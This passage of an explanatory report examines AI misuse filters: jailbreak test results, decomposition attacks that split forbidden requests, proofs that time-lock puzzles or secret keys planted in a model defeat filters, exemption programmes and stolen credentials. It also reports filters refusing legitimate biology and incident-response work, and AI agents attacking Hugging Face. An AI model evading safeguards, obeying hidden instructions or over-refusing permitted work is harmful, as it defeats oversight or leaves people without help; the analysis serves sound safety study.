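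An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. A weapons filter may block a microbiologist every day and will probably never block someone planning a holiday. In May 2025, when Anthropic first put these classifiers on a commercial model, it called false positives "inevitable" in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. By then the filter's constitution had three categories, and much of a microbiologist's work could fall into the middle one, which covered uses that might be legitimate but were also relevant to weapons.

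For Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in 2026, Anthropic accepted many more false alarms. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company set a much wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. The classifiers triggered even on requests that Anthropic knew were probably harmless, so that only requests that looked very clearly safe would pass. This affected biologists severely enough that Anthropic addressed it separately, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The system blocked many legitimate biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. A weaker answer is better than a refusal, but biologists still got worse help because of a risk that hardly any of them posed.

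Despite the wide margin, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to suspend Fable 5 for two weeks over a jailbreak, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* describes. Amazon had reported the technique. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked it in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to the Miami Herald, and a US government testing centre checked the result. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding.

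Blocking 99 per cent of a known attack is a useful repair, but it doesn't show how well the filter will block the next one. Anthropic's research found that retraining a classifier on variations of an observed jailbreak helps more against similar attacks than against different ones.

### How long do safeguards hold?

A developer that tests its own product has reasons to want a good result, so outside tests matter. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models from several companies and helps them fix the weaknesses it finds. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute's experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

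The time they needed varied widely. In tests of two models released six months apart, an expert took 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. The comparison is evidence of progress, but it covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects.

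In the same report, one model withstood attacks on its biological safeguards for about five hours but took only 10 minutes to break on another kind of harmful request. The time needed to break two recent models from different companies differed about tenfold within the same subject. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and the AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Because software can now search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to find one are a less reliable measure of protection.

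A later comparison found an even wider gap between companies. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5, at a cost of about $58 each, and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of $14,200.

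Good filters can therefore stop an outsider who relies on published methods, while weak ones barely slow them down. But FAR.AI calls its test "a floor, not a ceiling" because it didn't search for entirely new attacks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that someone did find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which got the model to help with cyberattacks. Fable 5's clean result may also be partly due to its wide safety margin, which frustrated legitimate users.

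### The stranger in the tests

Anthropic designed its filters to stop people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want substantial help with a weapon over a long period. The filters aren't meant to block single facts that anyone can look up. When Anthropic first used them on a commercial model, they covered only biological weapons.

The paid testers had some advantages over a real outsider. They could fail thousands of times without hiding what they were doing, and in the later campaigns they received sample questions and the scoring rules. A real outsider would also have to get past Anthropic's offline monitoring, in which slower, more accurate systems look for harmful use afterward. The published rates may therefore overstate how easily an ordinary outsider would succeed.

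But all these tests assume that the attacker has ordinary access and that the filter reads every request, so the success rates they measure don't apply to requests the filter never reads. The red-teamers couldn't change the filter's settings or borrow an administrator's account, and they had no filter exemption of the kind Anthropic gives some vetted customers.

The tests also rely on the content of a request to identify the attacker, which works when a red-teamer asks for something on the forbidden list. Adding "confidential prices" to the constitution would block requests from the invented firm's honest buyers as well as the dishonest one, because the text of a request may not show what the person intends to do with the answer.

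The AI Security Institute tested one kind of access similar to that of an employee who has copied a model's weights. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run the models without filters and undo their training to refuse. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for such a model in about 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended model whose developer kept the weights private.

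## What can a filter not learn from the text of a request?

A filter that reads only the words of a request can't tell a dishonest buyer at the invented firm from an honest one who asks for supplier prices in the same words. This missing information is one of three limits on filters. The second is that individually harmless requests can be harmful in combination. The third is that the text may contain a harmful instruction that takes more computation to uncover than the filter has available. The three limits rest on different evidence and have different remedies.

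### The same words from two people

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a request is harmful before anyone reads it. At the firm, ten of the day's 50,000 requests are harmful, so the prior odds are 10 to 49,990, or 1 to 4,999. The likelihood ratio is the share of harmful requests that have a given feature, divided by the share of harmless requests that have it.

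When harmful requests look different from harmless ones, the likelihood ratio of a flag can be very large. Suppose a weapons filter flags 95 per cent of harmful requests and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The ratio is then 950. If the odds that a request is harmful start at 1 to 4,999, a flag raises them to 950 to 4,999, or about a one in six chance.

Now suppose that one in 500 honest requests and one in 500 dishonest requests read "Compare our three suppliers' current prices". The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds that a request with this text is dishonest stay at 1 to 4,999. A better classifier can't improve on this, because it scores only the text, so identical requests get the same score. If it blocks this sentence, it blocks 4,999 honest requests for every dishonest one.

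The ratio compares how often thieves and honest buyers send the same words, so it can differ from 1 even when both can send them. A careless thief might ask for every price file at once, which honest buyers rarely do, and a filter could learn to flag that. But an insider who knows what normal work looks like can bring the ratio close to 1 by imitating it, and she has little to imitate if her job already involves the files she wants.

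The problem also arises in public chatbots. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of real security questions, notes that one person may ask a model to polish a phishing email while another asks it to draft a reply that wastes the scammer's time. It recommends that developers measure missed attacks and wrongful refusals together, since reducing only one makes the other worse.

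### What identity, purpose and history add

The firm has other records that could distinguish the two buyers. The table uses invented percentages to show how three facts from those records would change the odds for a request about prices.

| Evidence | Share of harmful requests | Share of harmless requests | Likelihood ratio | Odds after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the request | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 | 1 to 4,999 |
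| Identity: the account belongs to someone outside purchasing | 60% | 3% | 20 | about 1 to 250 |
| Purpose: no open purchase matches the request | 80% | 8% | 10 | about 1 to 25 |
| History: the account opened ten times its usual number of price files this week | 50% | 1% | 50 | about 2 to 1 |

Together, these facts raise the chance of harm from one in 5,000 to about two in three. This calculation assumes that the facts are independent of one another within each group, which they often aren't. An honest employee who has just moved into purchasing might have an out-of-date account record, no purchases in her name yet and a lot of files to read. Because innocent causes like this produce all three signs at once, the real chance would be lower than two in three.

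Evidence of a request's purpose has to come from a record that the employee doesn't control. Anyone can type "I need this for the spring tender", so the sentence is little evidence of purpose unless software checks it against the list of tenders.

Context can also make a guilty person look innocent. If the dishonest employee works in purchasing, has a matching purchase open and reads her usual number of files, the odds fall to about 1 to 110,000 using the same invented percentages, and she looks much safer than the average employee. On these figures, 24 per cent of harmful requests would show all three warning signs, so an alarm that required all three would miss the other 76 per cent.

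### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose a firm forbids its assistant to reveal the price it plans to bid for a contract. In three separate conversations, an employee asks for the cost of materials (£400,000), the cost of labour (£250,000) and the firm's usual margin (12 per cent). Many people need these figures for their work, and none of the answers contains the bid. But the employee can work out a bid of £728,000 by adding 12 per cent to the total cost of £650,000.

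Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, put this argument in general form. They describe a filter as a check on whether a piece of text belongs to a set of permitted texts, *P*. Often, a forbidden text *w* can be broken up as follows:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

Each piece *e* belongs to *P*, and *S* is the structure that joins the pieces. The user requests each piece in a separate conversation and joins them elsewhere. The filter correctly finds each piece permitted, but it has no access to the structure or the other pieces. Glukhov and colleagues' main example is malicious software, whose individual functions can all have ordinary uses.

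More accurate classification of single exchanges can't stop someone from splitting a forbidden request into permitted pieces, because the filter already classifies each piece correctly. The developer could forbid the pieces as well, but this would block everyone with an honest use for them. Forbidding every possible piece would eventually mean forbidding individual letters, which would make the model useless.

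Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the example of letters also shows where the argument is weak. Someone who can arrange letters into a forbidden text must already know the text, so the model has told them nothing. An attacker gains only by knowing the structure while lacking some of the pieces, and Glukhov and colleagues think the risk has to be judged case by case. Composition probably favours insiders, because an employee who has prepared bids for years knows exactly how one is put together, while a student who wants a weapon may not know which pieces to ask for.

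The paper later appeared at a machine learning conference as *Position* (2024). A follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), argues that resistance to jailbreaks creates "a false sense of safety" if testers check only whether each answer is dangerous, and that they should also measure how much the answers help someone work out forbidden information. It concedes that a proper defence will make the model less useful to honest people.

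### Who is combining the answers?

A monitor that keeps a record of earlier requests has a better chance of detecting misuse than a filter that classifies each exchange alone. *Magnet* (2026) proposes examining the abilities a user has accumulated over their whole history. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) addresses attackers who spread their requests over separate sessions so no single conversation contains the pattern. Its defence searches a large store of past queries for related ones before classifying a new query.

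Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied how much memory helps when the service can't tell which accounts belong together. They compare two situations in which three accounts each request one piece of a forbidden task. In one, the accounts belong to strangers, and in the other, a single attacker controls all three and combines the answers. The service receives the same requests from the same accounts in the same order, so it must act the same way in both. They prove that nothing the service computes from those requests, including draft answers and the model's activations, can help it tell the situations apart.

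The service can still refuse some of the requests, but honest users pay for it. In the bid example, suppose that for each thief collecting the figures, 40 honest employees ask for the margin and even more ask for the other two. If nothing distinguishes the thief, the cheapest certain defence is to refuse the margin to everyone, at a cost of 40 wrongful refusals. Doing this half the time would halve both the cost and the protection. Sun and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and with one attempt at each piece, the lowest possible rate of successful attacks is:

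max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

Here *B* is the average number of honest requests the service refuses, and *D* is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack.

The researchers then built 91 programming tasks that commercial models refused to do when asked directly. The tasks broke down into 365 requests that a model would answer individually. The researchers also generated 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of programming. Even an ideal defender that knew exactly what each request supplied would have had to refuse 17.5 per cent of the harmless requests to stop every attack.

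Real defences did worse, especially when attackers could try again. Sun and colleagues allowed each defence to refuse at most 1 per cent of the harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. All ten policies they tested either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. In a separate test, an attacker that learned only from which requests the service blocked succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for one that never adapted. But a reference monitor that knew who would combine the answers stopped every attack and refused no honest requests.

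These results are close to a worst case for the defender because the researchers made the attackers' requests interchangeable with honest ones. Real attackers may leave clues in their timing or wording. The tasks were also synthetic and all concerned computer security.

Most firms know more about their users than the service in this experiment did. An employee can't easily create new company accounts, so her login links her requests, and a firm that checks her history could notice her collecting the parts of a bid. In this respect, a lone insider should be easier to catch than an anonymous outsider. But two colleagues could still each ask for part of the answer and combine the parts in person.

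### When reading the text takes too much work

A filter may also have all the information it needs but be unable to interpret it. Glukhov and colleagues gave an early version of this argument using Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is malicious. They admit that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but think it explains why virus detection is so difficult in practice.

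Glukhov and colleagues also argue that if the model can encode its answers in a way that the user can decode but the filter can't, any answer that looks innocent could be an encoded forbidden one. The filter must then allow everything or nothing. This result applies to a filter that reads only the answer. They say it does not carry over to one that also reads the request, as an exchange classifier does.

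Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to prove stronger results in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. In their setup, a filter reads each prompt (the text sent to the model) and either rejects it or passes it on. The filter's developer can train it by trying prompts on the model, but the filter can't look inside the model and runs much faster than the model. It also has to accept nearly all ordinary prompts, because a filter that rejected everything would be safe but useless.

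The main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages "to the future". The maker can create such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a long and predictable amount of computation to solve it. The maker chooses two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* with a starting number *r*. The solver has to square *r* a total of *t* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*:

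solution = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

As a toy example, take *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, so that *n* = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker knows *p* and *q*, so she can take a shortcut. She divides 2^10, or 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keeps the remainder, 4. Then she computes 2^4, which is also 16. With very large primes and billions of squarings, she would still finish almost at once. The solver would have to do every step in order, and extra processors wouldn't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers believe there is no shortcut without *p* and *q*, but nobody has proved it.

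The attacker in Theorem 1 uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction. A language model uses random numbers to choose among possible next words. Ball and colleagues devised a way to generate text so that a program that knows the method can recover those numbers from it. In their construction, the attacker replaces the numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted instruction, which together look random, so the resulting prompt reads like an ordinary request. A specially built model recovers the puzzle and the encrypted instruction from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it.

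The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and an unsolved puzzle looks like random numbers, so the filter can't distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. The theorem covers every filter that runs significantly faster than the model, provided that time-lock puzzles exist. The effect is similar to a likelihood ratio of 1. But unlike the dishonest buyer's sentence, which contained nothing about her purpose, this prompt contains the harmful instruction, and a slower filter could find it.

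### A secret shared with the model

In Theorem 2, the attacker and the model share a secret key that the filter doesn't have. The attacker uses the key to hide an instruction in an ordinary-looking prompt, and the model uses the same key to recover it. No filter that runs in polynomial time can then tell these prompts from innocent ones, even if it uses far more computation than the model. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual theoretical standard for a practical computation.

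The theorem needs only the weak assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most of modern cryptography also depends on. Hiding a single message doesn't require even this assumption. If the key is random, as long as the instruction and used only once, the encrypted instruction looks perfectly random to anyone without the key, and no amount of computation will reveal the original. Theorem 3 shows that the filter also fails when the model has a published key and the filter has it too, because only the model has the matching private key.

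Ball and colleagues accept that such cooperation between a model and its attacker may be uncommon. Their theorem assumes that the key is already in the model, but it seems to follow that someone able to alter the model could put it there. An engineer who did so could later send prompts from an ordinary account, and a filter outside the model would have no feasible way to recognise them. Unlike an outsider, the engineer would not first have to find a weakness in the model. The theorem does not address how difficult it would be to plant such hidden behaviour in a real model or whether the engineer's colleagues would notice.

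Theorem 4 concerns filters that check the model's answers. It shows that for any model there could be a second model, and a way of measuring harm, such that the second model's answers are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This is true even of a filter that uses more computation than the model. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. The harm might appear only after someone carried out the plan.

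This theorem is less worrying for many everyday leaks. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, and anyone can recognise a copy of the payroll. The theorem matters for answers whose effects are hard to foresee. The researchers also constructed its measure of harm for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show how many real harms are this well hidden.

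Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) later published a revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, in which Theorem 2 became Theorem 4.1 and Theorem 4 became Theorem 2.

### Do the theorems apply to real models?

Theorem 1 states that for any honest model there could be an altered version that defeats the filter, and the altered version contains a routine for finding and solving puzzles. The theorem does not show that an honestly trained, deployed model is already open to attack. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) make the same point in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) read the results more broadly, to mean that every system protected by filters will always be vulnerable.

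Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, may have to filter a model it can't inspect. The regulator then wants a guarantee that the filter works whatever is inside the model, and a single possible counterexample rules that out. This is a good reply for regulators and for firms that rent a model they have no reason to trust, but it is weaker for a developer that trained the model itself and controlled who could change it.

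The revised paper adds small experiments. Out of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, Meta's Llama Guard 2 let 34 per cent through and Google's ShieldGemma let 79 per cent through. When the researchers disguised the prompts so that they took some work to read, Llama Guard 2's figure rose to between 66 and 88 per cent. ShieldGemma's rose in four cases out of five, to as much as 92 per cent. These results support the general idea that a weak filter can miss what a stronger model understands. But both filters were small, and a better one might recognise such simple disguises. Getting past the filter also didn't guarantee a harmful answer, and the researchers gave only two examples of success against a leading commercial model.

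A stronger filter is one possible response. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must use at least as much computation for safety as for capability. Theorem 1 shows that much less may be too little, but it doesn't show that an equal amount would be enough. Marinov and Fitzgerald write in their notes that prompts designed to evade a filter might get past even one as powerful as the model. They also object on practical grounds that anyone who had an equally capable filter and trusted it could use it in place of the model.

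The theorems also assume that the filter is outside the model. The linear probes in Anthropic's newest system read the model's activations, so the proofs don't cover them directly. If a model decoded a hidden instruction, its activations might contain a trace that a probe could catch. Nobody has proved that this would always work, and an engineer who could alter the model might also be able to change what the probe reads. A probe wouldn't help with the other two limits either. The activations from the buyer's sentence contain no more information about her motives than the sentence does, and Sun and colleagues' proof of the other limit explicitly covers activations.

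A filter can be useful even if it can't catch every attack. Virus scanners stop many malicious programs, though they can't recognise all of them. Anthropic's classifiers similarly make an outsider work for hours on an attack that would otherwise take minutes, and a theorem about a specially built model doesn't remove that delay.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely more on access controls and monitoring of users. In one design they outline, the system treats some users and sources of text as trustworthy and keeps text from the others away from sensitive tools or data. Such controls work even when a filter can't interpret the text. But somebody has to decide whom to trust, and the dishonest buyer would be among the trusted users.

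## What happens when vetted users are excused from the filters?

AI developers already decide which customers to trust, and they exempt some of those customers from filters. A virologist working on a vaccine and an analyst studying malware both ask questions that a good filter would block if they came from a stranger. For exempt customers, the developer relies on a check of who is asking, which the text of a request can't provide.

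### What strict filters cost experts

Anthropic tested its biological filters on the Virology Capabilities Test before first releasing a model with them. The test is a set of difficult virology questions that leaves out some clearly hazardous material. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the filters blocked either the question or the answer in 72.3 per cent of cases. The company presented this as good coverage, which it is against an attacker, but a virologist who asked the same questions would get help with only about one in four.

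Repairing a filter can increase false alarms. When Anthropic retrained one on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent, but the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thinks training on more examples of harmless biology would probably reduce it.

Exemptions let a developer keep its filters strict for everyone else. Anthropic also expects exemptions to weaken the incentive to look for jailbreaks, because people with a legitimate need can apply for one instead.

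### Anthropic's procedure for biology

In May 2025 Anthropic said it would consider exemptions from its filters only for organisations with which it already had a relationship. Its staff manually check that each organisation is legitimate, has basic security measures and has followed Anthropic's usage policy. An approved customer is exempt from certain filter actions, but Anthropic continues to monitor its use of the model. Anthropic can switch the filters back on if it sees signs of misuse or of work outside the agreed scope.

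Anthropic's policy requires the other controls on a trusted user to provide "equivalent levels of assurance" to the safeguards they replace. Anthropic lists these controls but gives no measurements to show that they are equivalent, only its judgement that abuse of an exemption is unlikely. It does give figures for attacks by strangers: the hours that testers needed, the share of attacks blocked, and an estimate that powerful public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

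Anthropic considers successful abuse unlikely, whether by a dishonest applicant who passes the vetting or by a thief who steals an approved customer's API key, the password that the customer's software uses to reach the model. It still pays outside firms to look for leaked keys, and especially for markets in keys from exempted organisations.

### Cyber access in late 2026

The largest exemption programmes now concern computer security. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged two earlier schemes into one with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). One of these, Project Glasswing, had given organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models for this work. OpenAI runs a two-tier programme called Daybreak. The table takes the details of Anthropic's tiers from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions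 for verified defenders* (2026) and those of Daybreak from OpenAI's description at the end of November.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own systems, infrastructure operators, small security firms, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, and finding and confirming vulnerabilities |
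| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, such as security testing firms and government teams | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test; blocks remain on actions such as deploying ransomware |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A small group that Anthropic reviews together with the US government | The fewest blocks, for testing power grids, flight systems, bank transfer networks and similar systems |
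| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults who apply as individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals from several general models, but usually not from the newest |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, and a few individuals by exception | Fewer refusals from the newest models too, and access to specialised cyber models |

OpenAI requires a further approval for its most powerful cyber model. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the company released the model on 5 November to selected Daybreak Red customers and rated it "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework. By default, the model accepts requests from a customer's software only if they come from a network that OpenAI has approved. This restriction would stop someone who had stolen only the customer's key, but not an employee or contractor working inside the approved network.

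Daybreak also now controls more precisely who inside a company gets the exemption. In an earlier version of the programme, described in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a customer that wanted to limit access to certain staff had to arrange a separate workspace. By November, reduced refusals were off by default even after approval. An administrator had to turn them on for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's main coding app the user also had to turn them on for each request.

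This applies least privilege to the exemption. At the invented firm, an exemption for all 5,000 employees would include both dishonest ones. If it covered only a security team of 25, and the team's members were as likely to be dishonest as other employees, the chance that it included either of them would be about one in a hundred.

Both companies rely on monitoring approved customers, but they disclose little about what they log. Anthropic requires customers to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. The exception is for organisations already approved to use its most capable models with zero data retention, which means that Anthropic doesn't store their requests and answers. They can join the programme on the same terms until Anthropic introduces a system that lets customers hold the data themselves. At OpenAI, approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, and a project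 with zero data retention must set up a separate safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber.

### How much does an exemption unlock?

Anthropic tested its access levels with ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyberattack. Claude Opus 5.5 tried each challenge five times at each level. When no exemption applied, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

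That last result is a success rate of 68 per cent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model's rate with no safeguards is 67.6 per cent. Anthropic is confident from the results that it can share these abilities safely. They do show that the Defense tier can block most attack work by people approved only for defence. On these challenges, though, the filters gave no measurable protection against a Red Team customer, so safety depended on the customer's honesty and on whatever misuse monitoring would catch.

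Exemptions can remove two barriers, the filters around the model and the model's own training to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) separates the two in its figures for how often models completed requests for advanced attack work. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 per cent with its usual safeguards. Daybreak Blue removed the filters, but the figure rose only to 2.0 per cent because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and offered through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

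For this kind of request, access to a different model mattered far more than removing the filters. The test covered only advanced requests, which Daybreak Blue is not meant for, so it gives little evidence of how much that tier helps with everyday defence. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from human misuse and from the models' own behaviour.

### What does the vetting prove?

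Vetting mostly establishes facts about an organisation, such as whether a security firm exists, has real clients and has broken the rules before. But the person who misuses the exemption may be an employee who joined last month, a contractor, or a stranger with an employee's password. When Jérôme Kerviel was hiding his trades at Société Générale, the company would still have passed any check on whether it was a real bank.

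The application form for OpenAI's programme includes an identity check using a government document, but only for the person who submits it. OpenAI's contract terms require the customer to limit access to staff who need it, keep its credentials private and report any suspected misuse immediately. The customer is responsible for everything anyone does with those credentials, and must cover OpenAI's losses if a third party claims damages because someone broke the rules.

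These terms give a company a strong financial reason to supervise its staff. They do less to deter an employee who plans to disappear, and the company can report only the misuse it notices. OpenAI says on the same form that it does not expect the measures to stop every kind of misuse.

Individuals are easier to identify but harder to vet, because they may have no employer to vouch for them or supervise their work. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, small devices that make a stolen password useless on its own.

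Developers also have trouble checking whether a customer has permission to attack a particular system, because a professional tester and a criminal can both say that a target belongs to a client. GPT-6 Cyber comes with checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. In OpenAI's test, which placed easy but forbidden targets around the permitted one, the model attacked something out of bounds in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor. The test measured how well the model keeps to the scope a user sets, but not what happens when the user lies about that scope.

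An exemption also makes it harder to identify a dishonest user from the content of their requests. At the invented firm, a request for working attack code from the purchasing department would be a strong warning sign. From the professional testers, who are exempt from the filters, the same request would be routine, so it would do little to distinguish a dishonest tester from an honest one (the likelihood ratio would be close to 1).

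### Stolen and borrowed access

The best-documented abuse of customer accounts involves a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the people behind it in a US federal court. The company alleges that they collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to reach its AI service and changed what the service would do. It says they then resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

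The thieves in this case were in-perimeter attackers but not insiders. Vetting would not have stopped them, because they took genuine customers' credentials. The case also shows that people will buy illicit access to a guarded model. The scheme Microsoft describes did not require the customers to have filter exemptions, and the group had to get around the safeguards itself. A key from an exempted customer would have saved the group some of that work and could presumably have sold for more.

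Press reports in April 2026 described a case closer to the trusted-access programmes, in which outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was then offering the model only to selected organisations. These reports are weaker evidence than a detailed legal complaint, and a single incident can't show how common such access is. If the reports are right, the checks on the selected organisations didn't stop the outsiders because they came in through a different company's staff.

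### Customers who train the model

Several developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. A developer can screen the examples for harmful content, but this has a limit similar to that of filters that read one request at a time. Xander Davies and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), built sets of training examples that together taught a model to answer harmful questions, even though each example looked harmless and passed a check on its own.

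A customer who combined fine-tuning with a filter exemption could weaken both the filters and the model's training to refuse. OpenAI avoids this combination for its specialised cyber model, for which *Daybreak Red* lists fine-tuning as unsupported. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report says fine-tuning access may make safeguards harder to enforce, and requires a new review before the company offers it for a model.

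### Defenders who were refused help

The strongest recent argument for exemptions comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help them work out what the intruders had done. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards couldn't distinguish people responding to an attack from attackers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the commercial models were Claude Opus and Fable.

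The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. OpenAI had switched off the attacking models' safety controls for a test. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) concludes that the guardrails constrained the defence but not the offence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that defenders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code in the middle of an attack. His company benefits when people use open models, but the refusals did happen.

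An exemption would have helped only if Hugging Face had obtained it beforehand and from the right developer. OpenAI admitted the company to its trusted programme after the attack, but membership would not have changed how Anthropic's models responded. Anthropic now aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days and says that Red Team reviews may take weeks, while the agents' break-in reportedly took hours. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* therefore advises security teams to test commercial models on real malicious material before they need them, and to keep a local model ready.

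Attackers can run open models too, so refusing an exemption doesn't deny anyone the abilities those models already have. The added exposure comes from the gap in ability between an exempted model and the best model anyone can download. That gap was small enough for GLM-5.2 to read attack logs, but it may be much larger for finding and exploiting unknown flaws. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working attacks on 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. Independent checks of such results remain limited.

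The same abilities make exemptions useful. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The count comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic believes the real total is at least five times higher. But a flaw still has to be fixed after it is found, and two days after announcing its new tiers, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Better evidence of a benefit comes from Firefox, where GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them.

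The case for exemptions is therefore strongest for defensive work such as reading logs and analysing malicious code. Filters clearly hinder this work, open models already offer an alternative, and Anthropic's test suggests that a developer can unlock it while still blocking most complete attacks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers still find the defensive tiers too restrictive, complaining that the limits on Daybreak Blue disadvantage them against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed. The case for the offensive tiers depends much more on how well vetting and monitoring work.

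### Misuse by vetted users

There is very little public evidence about what happens when vetted users are excused from the filters. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but its descriptions of the programme don't give the number of applicants rejected or members suspended, or the reasons. Anthropic's 2025 reports likewise contain no count of exempted customers, of keys stolen from them, or of times the company switched the filters back on. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate a rate of misuse, and a low rate might only mean that monitoring had missed most of it.

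A developer could test this without waiting for a real case. In 2025 Anthropic offered outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological filters. It could also pay testers to apply for an exemption under a false identity, or to misuse an approved account without its monitoring staff knowing about the test. The 2025 safeguards report doesn't describe either kind of test.

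## Does separating privileges stop an assistant from misusing its own access?

Vetting a customer doesn't help if the customer's assistant follows someone else's instructions. An assistant acts with its user's access rights, or with its own, while reading emails and documents written by other people, any of whom may be able to steer it. Engineers faced the same problem in ordinary software decades ago. Their usual remedy is privilege separation, splitting a system so that the part exposed to untrusted material has few privileges.

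### The confused deputy

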